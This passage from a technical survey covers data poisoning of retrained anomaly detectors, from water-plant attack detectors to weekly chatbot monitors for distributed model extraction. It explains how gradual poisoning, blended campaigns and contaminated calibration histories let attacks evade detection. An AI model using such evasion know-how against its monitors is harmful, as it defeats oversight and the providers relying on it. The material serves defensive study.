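Keeping all the old data makes it very hard to hide attacks that lie far from the normal data, but it prevents the detector from following legitimate drift, which is the purpose of retraining. A larger memory is a compromise because it slows the attacker and the detector's adaptation by the same factor.

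Keeping old data makes little difference against attacks close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web attack against requests recorded at a research institute, after making the attacks resemble ordinary requests in everything but their malicious content. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At 0.18 radii, a detector that keeps all its data can withstand only 9% more malicious inputs than one that doesn't. In an experiment with 250 requests in memory, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them. The detector in that experiment discarded the stored request most similar to each new one. This preserves variety in the memory, but the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of malicious requests.

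### Capping the attacker's share

These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. In practice, benign inputs keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the inputs. Each malicious input pushes the centre forward by up to 1/n radii, and each benign one pulls it back by D/n radii on average. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

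D = ν / (1 − ν)

This limit holds however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, which would not be enough for any of the 20 attacks. Solving for ν gives the share of traffic each attack requires, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked the calculation by simulating an attack that should have needed 15.2%. It succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

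An attacker might easily supply 15% of the data on a small website at night. On a busy chatbot, an attack 0.18 radii outside the boundary would need about 180,000 malicious prompts per million benign ones.

The bound assumes benign inputs keep the same average, so they pull the centre back to where it started. If benign traffic drifts, the centre follows it, and the attacker may be able to wait until the drift goes in a useful direction. The bound also applies only to a detector with a single centre. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct a small, separate cluster without changing much else, so a poisoned share of 1% might be enough if no benign inputs lie nearby.

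### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

As the sphere moves, some benign inputs fall outside it and raise false alarms. The detector doesn't learn from rejected inputs, so these no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the poisoning can speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. The expected shift is then at most

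D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii when the limit is 0.5%, slightly more than the 0.053 calculated before. The limit has to be tight, however, because the bound rises to 0.108 radii with a limit of 5% and to 0.170 with a limit of 10%. Many of the jailbreak detectors described earlier had false positive rates above 10% on unfamiliar benign prompts, so this safeguard would either stop their updates constantly or offer weak protection.

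In the web experiment, the detector's normal false positive rate was 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid stopping for minor disturbances. The operator needs enough benign data to estimate such low rates. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from them.

Drift can trigger the same safeguard. The rise in benign scores in the worked example would exceed any tight limit on false alarms, so the detector would stop updating when users most needed it to adapt. An attacker could also trigger the stop deliberately to keep an outdated detector in place. Stopping is still sensible if someone then examines the data, but a fully automatic rule turns a retrained detector back into a static one.

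### Opposite results on the same water plant

The autoencoders described at the start are harder to analyse mathematically, so researchers have tested them experimentally. Two studies by overlapping teams used the same data and reached opposite conclusions within a year. The data come from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at a university in Singapore, and cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

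In both studies, the attacker controls one sensor and sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. For example, the attacker might report a low water level while the tank is full, so that it overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. The operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm. Poisoning counts as successful only if the final attack goes undetected and normal data still cause no false alarms.

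In *Can't Boil This Frog* (February 2020), Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the recorded attacks by poisoning. They could not hide any at full size. Four went undetected after the researchers shrank the false readings, but one of these had an error below the threshold even before poisoning. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 exposed that attack, and poisoning could not hide it again. For the other three, adding two related signals to the model defeated the poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that autoencoders are robust to poisoning when physical laws tie their inputs together. For example, a false water level is hard to hide if the flow into the tank and the state of the pump contradict it.

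The second paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), appeared in December 2020. It tested seven attacks that also appear in the first paper, and all seven succeeded in at least one set-up. One of its two automated search methods succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector, and the other in 20.

The number of signals doesn't explain the reversal. Both studies used the same four signals and a threshold of 0.2 for two attacks on the first tank's level sensor. Poisoning failed in February even after the researchers had shrunk these attacks, but it succeeded in December with the attacks at full size. Several other things had also changed between the studies.

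| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Recordings of real attacks on the plant | The same kinds of change, applied to normal recordings |
| Size of the false readings, where the normal range is 1 | 0.58 to 22.6, roughly measured from the edge of the normal range | 0.83 to 1.0, measured from the true reading |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
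| Retraining | Recent normal data, ten times the length of the attack, plus the poisoned data | Starts from a model trained on all normal data, then adds recent and poisoned data |
| Final layer | No limit on outputs reported | Limits outputs to between −1 and 1 |
| Attacks hidden at full size | None of ten | All seven |

The change in the attacks is probably the most important. The recordings contained only the false readings, so in February the researchers did not know what the sensors would have shown without the attack. In December they solved this by altering normal recordings, for which they knew the true values. But this also changed how extreme the false readings were. In most of the recorded attacks, the false value was far beyond anything in the training data. If the true value is at one end of the normal range, a false reading can differ from it by the whole range and still lie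 within that range.

Both papers found the same pattern in artificial signals. In the December tests, poisoning could hide attacks as large as 0.9 when the false values began at the signal's lowest point, but no larger than 0.5 when they went beyond its highest point. The final layer set the 0.5 limit, so the comparison is not entirely fair. However, the February detector almost completely resisted attacks beyond the highest point. The new retraining procedure may also have contributed. Neither study changed one feature at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. The December paper does not discuss the earlier result.

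The later success shows that the February conclusion was too general, because excluding flagged data and modelling several related signals did not protect the detector from more moderate attacks. The success therefore doesn't show that poisoning could have hidden the real attacks as recorded.

### The threshold as a source of protection

Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be lowered from 0.2 to 0.05 on the plant's data without causing false alarms. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poisoned data and made some attacks impossible to hide. At 0.2, for example, the attacker needed only one or two poisoned samples to hide either of two attacks that changed the readings gradually. At 0.1, poisoning could hide one of these two attacks only from the detector that examined the shortest stretches of data.

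If the operator retrains a detector on whatever data it passes, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more poisoned data into the next training set.

Examining longer stretches of data also helped, and reduced the detector's F1 score only from 0.846 to about 0.83. In a further test on artificial signals, two detectors ran side by side, one using short stretches and one using long, and either could raise an alarm. The attacker could still defeat the pair, but needed 62 poisoned samples to hide an attack of size 0.5, compared with 8 and 5 for the individual detectors.

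An extended version, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), reports successful poisoning on data from two other water systems, one real and one simulated. It also relaxes the assumption that the attacker knows everything. In the cases where poisoned data worked against the training algorithm it was designed for, it also worked against two others 40% and 28% of the time. Data designed for an autoencoder didn't hide the attack from a convolutional network in any of 70 set-ups, but it lowered that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, so the network's resistance came partly from a larger margin. A second detector of a different type looks like a useful check, but it may not be immune.

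In a working plant, controllers respond to false readings by opening valves or changing flows, and these responses can reveal the poisoning or undo its effect. Recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to an attack, so the extended study used a simulated chemical plant. It found that a system whose controllers respond to false readings is considerably harder to poison. A chatbot has no such physical controller. Its users can send almost any text, and one prompt need not be consistent with the next.

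### Contaminated data without a clever attacker

Training data can also contain attacks because someone mislabelled a recording or merged the wrong files. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on the SWaT data after contaminating their training sets. In two tests, they added recorded attacks to the normal data, chosen either at random or for being closest to the normal average. In a third, they added noise to some of the normal readings. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the original training set.

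Attacks that entered the training data did the most damage, while the noise had little effect. Performance fell most for detectors based on distances to neighbouring examples or on local density. This makes sense because a stored attack makes every similar attack look as if it has a normal neighbour. The easily updated detectors in the first section share this weakness, since they learn by adding examples to an index. Autoencoders were in the middle, and PCA, Isolation Forest and two others were relatively stable. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would perform after training on contaminated data.

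Small amounts of extra traffic did great damage to PCA in the backbone network because Rubinstein and colleagues designed that traffic to exploit PCA's sensitivity to variance. PCA was stable in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, who used the same contaminated data for every detector and did not tailor the data to any of them. A detector can therefore be robust to careless data collection but vulnerable to an attacker who understands how it works.

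They also kept the data for choosing thresholds clean, so only the scoring model was contaminated. Contamination can also raise the threshold, as in the chat-monitoring example in the next section.

### How well the defences work

Excluding flagged inputs from retraining is the most common defence, and it is worth having because it prevents an attacker from changing the detector much in one step. But Kloft and Laskov and both industrial studies assumed that the operator was using this defence, and poisoning still often succeeded because many small changes can add up to a large one.

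It also excludes many of the inputs that the detector needs in order to adapt. In the earlier example where a tenth of benign prompts came from a new use, the detector flagged three quarters of them. If the operator leaves those out, the new use makes up less than 3% of the benign training data instead of 10%, and only its prompts that already looked normal remain. Having people check a sample of flagged prompts would reduce this problem.

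Capping each source's share of the training data has better theoretical support, since Kloft and Laskov's bound holds for an attack of any length. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a study of language model training, also found that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the amount. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had the same effect as training on twice as many of each. The paper notes that this result complicates earlier findings that the absolute number matters, so capping the share may not be enough for every kind of model.

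A cap also works only if the operator can tell sources apart. If each account may supply at most 0.1% of the training data, an attacker who needs a share of 15.2% has to control 152 accounts. That is much harder where accounts require payment or proof of identity than where they are free. On the backbone network, a single site could do great damage by adding a modest amount of traffic, because the effect depended on how much the traffic varied as well as its volume.

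Robust fitting directly limits that kind of influence, and the *ANTIDOTE* results suggest that it can do so with very little loss of detection performance. It is least suitable when legitimate use is splitting into several groups. In that case, an operator could fit the model robustly and then add new benign groups by hand once someone has checked them.

Drift alarms are a poor substitute for these measures. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned detectors for networks of connected devices and recorded whether a standard drift test raised an alarm on the poisoned samples. It never did when the attacker flipped labels. In one test with added noise, one of the undefended detector's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. This criterion is strict, because a drift test usually needs several errors before it reacts, and an alarm shortly after the poisoned sample would not count. Still, an operator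 could not have used the alarms to find the poisoned data. Attackers can also target the drift detectors themselves. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers affect the accompanying drift detectors differently, so testing only the classifier would not show how an attack affects the drift detector.

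The remaining defence is to test every new version on trusted data before using it. A test on benign inputs alone would catch poisoning that causes false alarms, but it would miss the successful attacks in the industrial studies, which by definition caused no false alarms on clean data. The trusted set therefore also needs attacks of the kind the poisoning is meant to hide. For example, in a test with 50 attacks on the poisoned route, the backbone detector's misses would rise from about 2 to 12, but a test with 50 attacks on other routes might show no change.

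Comparing each retrained detector only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose an operator accepts any update that lowers the detection rate by at most half a percentage point. After 39 weekly updates, the rate could have fallen by 19.5 points without a single failed test. Comparing each new version with the original detector on the same attacks would reveal the decline much earlier, so the operator should keep the original even after it has become too outdated to use on live traffic.

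## Weekly thresholds on a million chat messages

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested thresholds week by week on a log of real chatbot conversations and also recommends keeping old versions beside current ones. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack, against a target of 1%. Recalculating them from recent history brought the best detectors close to the target, but a slowly growing attack could then raise the threshold and escape detection.

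### Looking for groups of accounts

The attack in this study is model extraction, which RAND's *Model Extraction* describes as systematically querying a model and training a copy on the answers. Attackers can spread the queries over many accounts so that each looks like an ordinary user. A follow-up study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), cites a provider's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. The monitor therefore searches each week's traffic for a group of accounts whose prompts are unusual when taken together.

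The traffic comes from WildChat, which also supplied the benign prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million English messages from 56 weeks and used the last 24 weeks for testing. Khilar made many design choices based on results from those 24 weeks, so the results are optimistic. Khilar therefore froze the system and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May 6 to September 1, 2024, with thresholds based on the 31 weeks before them.

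Those 17 weeks end just before the daily number of conversations becomes erratic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), another study of WildChat, uses only conversations from before September 2024 because the daily count has huge spikes after that. The frozen test therefore covers gradual change but not sudden jumps of that size.

To simulate an attack, Khilar added 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 maths problems a week. Each sent about 33, roughly as many prompts as an ordinary account sends. These accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts examined, but at a provider with 100,000 accounts they would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the attackers' share to 2.5% or less, no detector combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection. The detection rates below can therefore be used to compare thresholds, but not to predict how many attacks a real provider would catch.

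### Comparing each week with the month before

The monitor turns each account's prompts into embeddings and summarises them as a vector. It subtracts the vector expected from an account whose prompts were drawn at random from the previous four weeks of traffic, then divides the difference by the normal variation. The real vectors have hundreds of components, but this example uses one. If 4% of prompts in the previous four weeks were about mathematics, an account that sends 25 prompts would send one maths prompt on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. An account that sends six would be five standard deviations above average. If exams had raised the share to 16%, the average would be four and the standard deviation 1.8, so six maths prompts would be unremarkable.

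The reference month is part of the scoring model, so moving it forward each week is a mild form of retraining. The monitor then recalibrates its threshold by scoring whole past weeks the same way, each against the four weeks before it, and taking the 99th percentile of those scores.

An early experiment on eight test weeks separated the two updates. It used samples of 100 or 500 accounts, a target of 5% false alarms and a campaign of 5,000 prompts on a narrow topic.

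| | Nothing updated | Threshold updated | Threshold and reference updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 100 accounts | 18.8% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| False alarms, 500 accounts | 56.2% | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Campaigns detected, 100 accounts | 78% | 93% | 94% |
| Campaigns detected, 500 accounts | 44% | 78% | 71% |

Recalibration seems to have reduced both false alarms and misses, which the worked example in the first section suggests is impossible when only benign scores drift. Both could fall here because Khilar counts a detection only if the monitor raises an alarm with the campaign present and none with it absent. With false alarms in 56.2% of the larger samples, no more than about 44% of campaigns could count as detected, and the fixed threshold reached that limit. It probably raised an alarm almost every time a campaign was present, but it raised so many without one that an alarm was weak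 evidence of a campaign.

Moving the threshold accounted for most of the improvement. Moving the reference as well helped slightly with 100 accounts and not at all with 500, where false alarms stayed at more than five times the target. Khilar attributes the failure of fixed thresholds to individual users in later weeks who were more extreme than any in the calibration weeks, and to the traffic as a whole drifting far from any fixed reference.

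### Why shuffled accounts make a bad reference

Drawing artificial weeks at random from the pooled accounts of many past weeks is an easier way to build a reference, but it fails because it breaks up groups of ordinary users who act alike. Students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these groups, so the reference needs to keep them intact.

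Suppose that each of 50 past weeks has 200 accounts, including a different class of ten students with the same homework. The pool contains 10,000 accounts, so an artificial week of 200 includes each student with a probability of 2%. The chance that it includes at least three students from the same class is about 4%. A threshold based on artificial weeks would almost never reflect a group of even three, but every real week contains a group of ten, so the monitor would raise an alarm every week.

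In an experiment with simulated users who shared topics and trends, Khilar found that drawing accounts individually led to false alarms 31% of the time for one test and 100% for another. Drawing whole past weeks reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Benign groups also limit what any threshold can achieve. Let π be the probability that a week contains a benign group whose prompts are statistically identical to a campaign's. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α must then satisfy

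detection rate ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in 5% of weeks, a monitor limited to a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 20% of these campaigns. This is a realistic problem because customers who benchmark a model send prompts much like those of someone copying it. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard set of school maths problems from three or ten accounts, one of the main detectors flagged them in about 80% of weeks.

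### False alarms by detector

Recalibrating on whole past weeks worked better for some detectors than for others. The table gives false-alarm rates on the development data, with thresholds set on the preceding eight weeks to target a rate of 1%.

| Detector | What it measures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | Whether a group shares a topic without sending near-duplicates | 0.7% |
| Fraudar | Unusually dense links between accounts and topics | 2.9% |
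| Global stream | How concentrated all the week's prompts are | 4.1% |
| Per-account test | How unusual each account is by itself | 5.3% |
| Higher Criticism | Whether too many accounts are slightly unusual | 7.5% |
| Spectral test | The strongest pattern that accounts share | 7.8% |
| MMD | The difference between the week's prompts and past benign ones | 11.6% |
| Volume test | The busiest accounts' share of traffic | 14.2% |

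The two-scale test was the only one to meet the target. It picks out the group of accounts whose prompts deviate most strongly together, and calculates

T = log(concentration on broad topics) − log(concentration on near-duplicates)

If a change in traffic raises both concentrations by 30%, T stays the same. As a result, much of the weekly drift cancels out before anyone sets a threshold. By contrast, the busiest accounts' share of traffic depends directly on the number of users and how active they are. The choice of score can therefore matter as much as how often the operator recalibrates.

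The MMD result shows that an evaluation can greatly understate false alarms when it ignores time. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) reported false alarms of only 0.3% for their version of this test. They had split each set of benign prompts into calibration and test parts, so both came from the same source and period. When Khilar tested MMD on later weeks, false alarms rose to 11.6%, even though the threshold moved every week. Liu and colleagues warn that drift could make a fixed reference or threshold out of date.

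### The frozen test on 17 later weeks

For the final experiment, Khilar used the two-scale test and two variants that choose the suspicious group differently. Hollowed selection uses only the direction in which each account deviates from normal traffic, regardless of how far. An account that mixes its maths problems with ordinary prompts deviates less, but still towards mathematics, so 50 such accounts still deviate in the same direction. Multi-outlier selection scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

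With thresholds based on all earlier weeks, the three detectors raised false alarms 1.8% to 1.9% of the time. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the target rate. The true rate is quite uncertain because samples from the same week are not independent. On the development data, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 samples, but these came from only 24 weeks, so a rate as high as 12% is still plausible. If each week counts as one observation, Deng's method would need 299 attack-free weeks, or nearly six years, to guarantee a rate of 1%.

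Detection of the plain maths campaign also held up, at 86% for the two-scale test, 97% for multi-outlier selection and 100% for hollowed selection. When half of a campaign's prompts were ordinary, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 21% on the development data to zero on the later weeks, and multi-outlier selection's fell from 36% to 42% to zero. Hollowed selection caught 50% to 57% of these campaigns on the later weeks, slightly more than on the development data.

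An operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would not have noticed this loss. Benign users had meanwhile begun asking more similar things. Khilar measures this by comparing the strongest pattern that accounts share in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling the prompts among accounts. The ratio rose from 1.14 on the development data to 2.22 on the later weeks. As in the worked example where benign scores rise, a recalibrated threshold can keep false alarms near the target while the detector misses more attacks.

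### Eight weeks of history or all of it

A short history lets the threshold follow current traffic, but it can leave out rare events. If a large group of benign users forms in one week out of twenty, the last eight weeks have only a 34% chance of containing such a group, while the last 40 weeks have an 87% chance. An operator who uses eight weeks would often be surprised by the next such group. However, a long history keeps the threshold high long after an exceptional period has ended.

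Khilar's results include a simple scan that counts how many prompts fall under each topic. With thresholds from all earlier weeks, the scan had an acceptable false-alarm rate but caught only 3% of plain maths campaigns. Using thresholds from the last eight weeks raised this to 61%, with false alarms 1.5% of the time. The eight-week thresholds gave more false alarms in two other set-ups, 6% of the time with a different embedding model and 11% with a week's entire population.

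The length of the history hardly affected the two-scale test, as long as the history was clean. In the experiment on contaminated history described below, the test caught 80% of the uncontaminated campaigns using all earlier weeks and 79% using only eight. This would be expected for a score that drifts little.

### Adding up evidence over several weeks

A 1% threshold applied every week eventually produces false alarms. At the 1.9% rate measured in the frozen test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 independent weeks is 26%. Khilar found that about a quarter of attack-free runs raised one in that time.

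A conformal test martingale, such as the 0.5/√p test from the section on online calibration, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the martingale's value as the capital of a gambler who bets that the data have changed. If attack-free weeks are exchangeable with past ones, the bets are fair, so the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 100 without an attack.

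The cost is delay, because a single week can supply only so much evidence. Khilar's version multiplies the capital by

e(p) = (1 − p + p · ln p) / (p · (ln p)²)

With 40 samples from each of the past eight weeks, the history contains 320 scores, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/321. A p-value that low multiplies the capital by about 9.4. Two such weeks in a row bring the capital to 89, just short of the 100 needed for detection, so even the most obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect. A history of 1,240 scores would raise the maximum factor to 24 and reduce the delay to two weeks.

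The weekly threshold usually caught the plain maths campaign in its first week, while the martingale took three weeks. The attackers collected about 4,900 answers in three weeks, compared with 1,640 in one. Khilar estimates that a small model trained on the larger set would gain 12.7 percentage points on a test of school maths, compared with 8.8 from the smaller set. When half of the campaign's prompts were ordinary, the two-scale test took three weeks to detect it on the development data with the weekly threshold and 15 weeks with the martingale. Khilar did not run the martingale with hollowed selection, the most robust detector, and considers the detection delay for that combination the most important measurement missing from the study.

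In theory, the expected time to detection with a false-alarm limit of α is roughly

weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D

where D measures how much a week with the campaign differs statistically from one without it. With α = 0.01 the numerator is 4.6, so a D of 0.5 means about nine weeks and a D of 0.25 about eighteen. An attacker who blends in better gains time but not permanent safety, unless D falls to zero.

Quiet periods add to the delay, because a gambler who keeps betting when nothing has changed usually loses money. Under the 0.5/√p rule, the capital typically shrinks by 18% in each quiet week and falls to about 1/23,000 of its initial value after a year. A campaign that would have taken three weeks to detect at the start then takes seven. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reduces this loss by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers who start betting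 at different times. In the paper's experiments, when a shift followed 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

Standard conformal martingales also add each new observation to the history. In an experiment that switched from white wines to red, Vovk and colleagues saw the evidence stop growing in some runs because the red wines had become "a new normal". If the change is present from the start, the martingale has no earlier data to compare it with. In one such case, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that these martingales did not grow, even though the change was harmful. A campaign already running when the provider began keeping records could go undetected in the same way.

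### When the calibration weeks contain the campaign

Recalibration has a similar weakness. Khilar tested a campaign that had grown slowly through the eight weeks before the test, so both the reference month and the calibration history contained some of its prompts. The table compares detection on the 17 later weeks with and without this contamination.

| Detector | Weeks used for the threshold | Clean history | Contaminated history |
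|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection | All earlier weeks | 98% | 32% |
| Two-scale test | All earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Two-scale test | Last eight | 79% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier selection | All earlier weeks | 89% | 0% |

Contamination affects both the detector's scores and its threshold. In the maths example, a campaign that raised last month's share of maths prompts from 4% to 16% would have the same effect on scores as an exam season, making further maths prompts look normal. High scores from the campaign's earlier weeks also stay in the history and raise the threshold. The gradual poisoning of network detectors described in the previous section distorted the model of normal traffic in much the same way.

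A long history offers little protection, because a 99th percentile depends only on the highest 1% of scores. At 40 samples a week, 31 weeks give 1,240 scores, and the threshold is about the twelfth highest. A single week in which the campaign scores above normal traffic adds 40 high scores, more than three times the number that determines the threshold. The history would have to be 100 weeks long for one such week to make up only 1% of it, and 800 weeks, or about 15 years, for eight such weeks to do so.

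This arithmetic explains why a long history didn't help, but not why the two-scale test did so much worse with all earlier weeks than with the last eight. The last eight weeks were all contaminated, so a threshold based on them alone should be at least as high as one based on all earlier weeks. Seventeen test weeks are too few to conclude that short histories are safer.

Contamination can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues added attack prompts to the benign reference for their MMD test and recalculated the threshold. When attacks made up 1% of the reference, false alarms stayed at 1.1%, but detection of traffic containing 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the test flagged 62.7% of clean traffic and only 0.3% of traffic containing 5% attacks. The test measures any difference from the reference, so clean traffic now looked anomalous and traffic with the same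 share of attacks as the reference looked normal.

### Frozen copies beside rolling ones

Khilar advises providers to keep a frozen reference and a frozen calibration set beside the rolling ones, and to audit how the thresholds move. The study includes two experiments with frozen data but does not test the full arrangement. In the first, on the development data, slow growth had cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 95% to 12%. A reference frozen on early weeks raised it to 44%, but with false alarms 5.2% of the time. The second experiment tracked the gap between scores against frozen and rolling references, which a slow campaign was expected to widen. This detected only 3% of such campaigns. Khilar leaves a working defence to future work.

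Ordinary drift probably explains much of this, since it also widens the gap between the two references. It can move an audited threshold too, for example when benign users' prompts become more alike, as they did between the two WildChat periods.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, show how to compare a stream with a fixed sample while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. New data cannot contaminate the sample, but the sample's size limits how reliably any such test can detect a change, however long the test runs. Like the other guarantees, their false-alarm guarantee fails when attack-free data drift.

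Another option is to clean the rolling history. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* points out that deleting the highest past scores also removes unusual benign examples and so causes too many false alarms. It instead proposes having people label the highest-scoring examples and deleting only the confirmed outliers, and it tested budgets as small as 50 labels. About a dozen scores determine the threshold in a history of 1,240, so a provider could review the accounts behind them. However, the paper's analysis assumes that the outliers are not adversarial, and attackers who spread a campaign over many accounts try to make each account look harmless to a reviewer.

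A frozen copy still adds little work to a weekly monitor. If it raises false alarms in 12% of weeks, staff investigate about six extra cases a year, whereas the same rate in a detector that scores every prompt would mean 120,000 false alarms per million prompts. The provider could investigate when only the frozen copy raises an alarm and leave automatic action to the rolling version. It would have to base the frozen copy on a period it had good reason to believe was clean, and expect more false alarms as the copy aged. Reviewers would also need information beyond the prompts, such as payment records, to distinguish a campaign from a customer running a benchmark.
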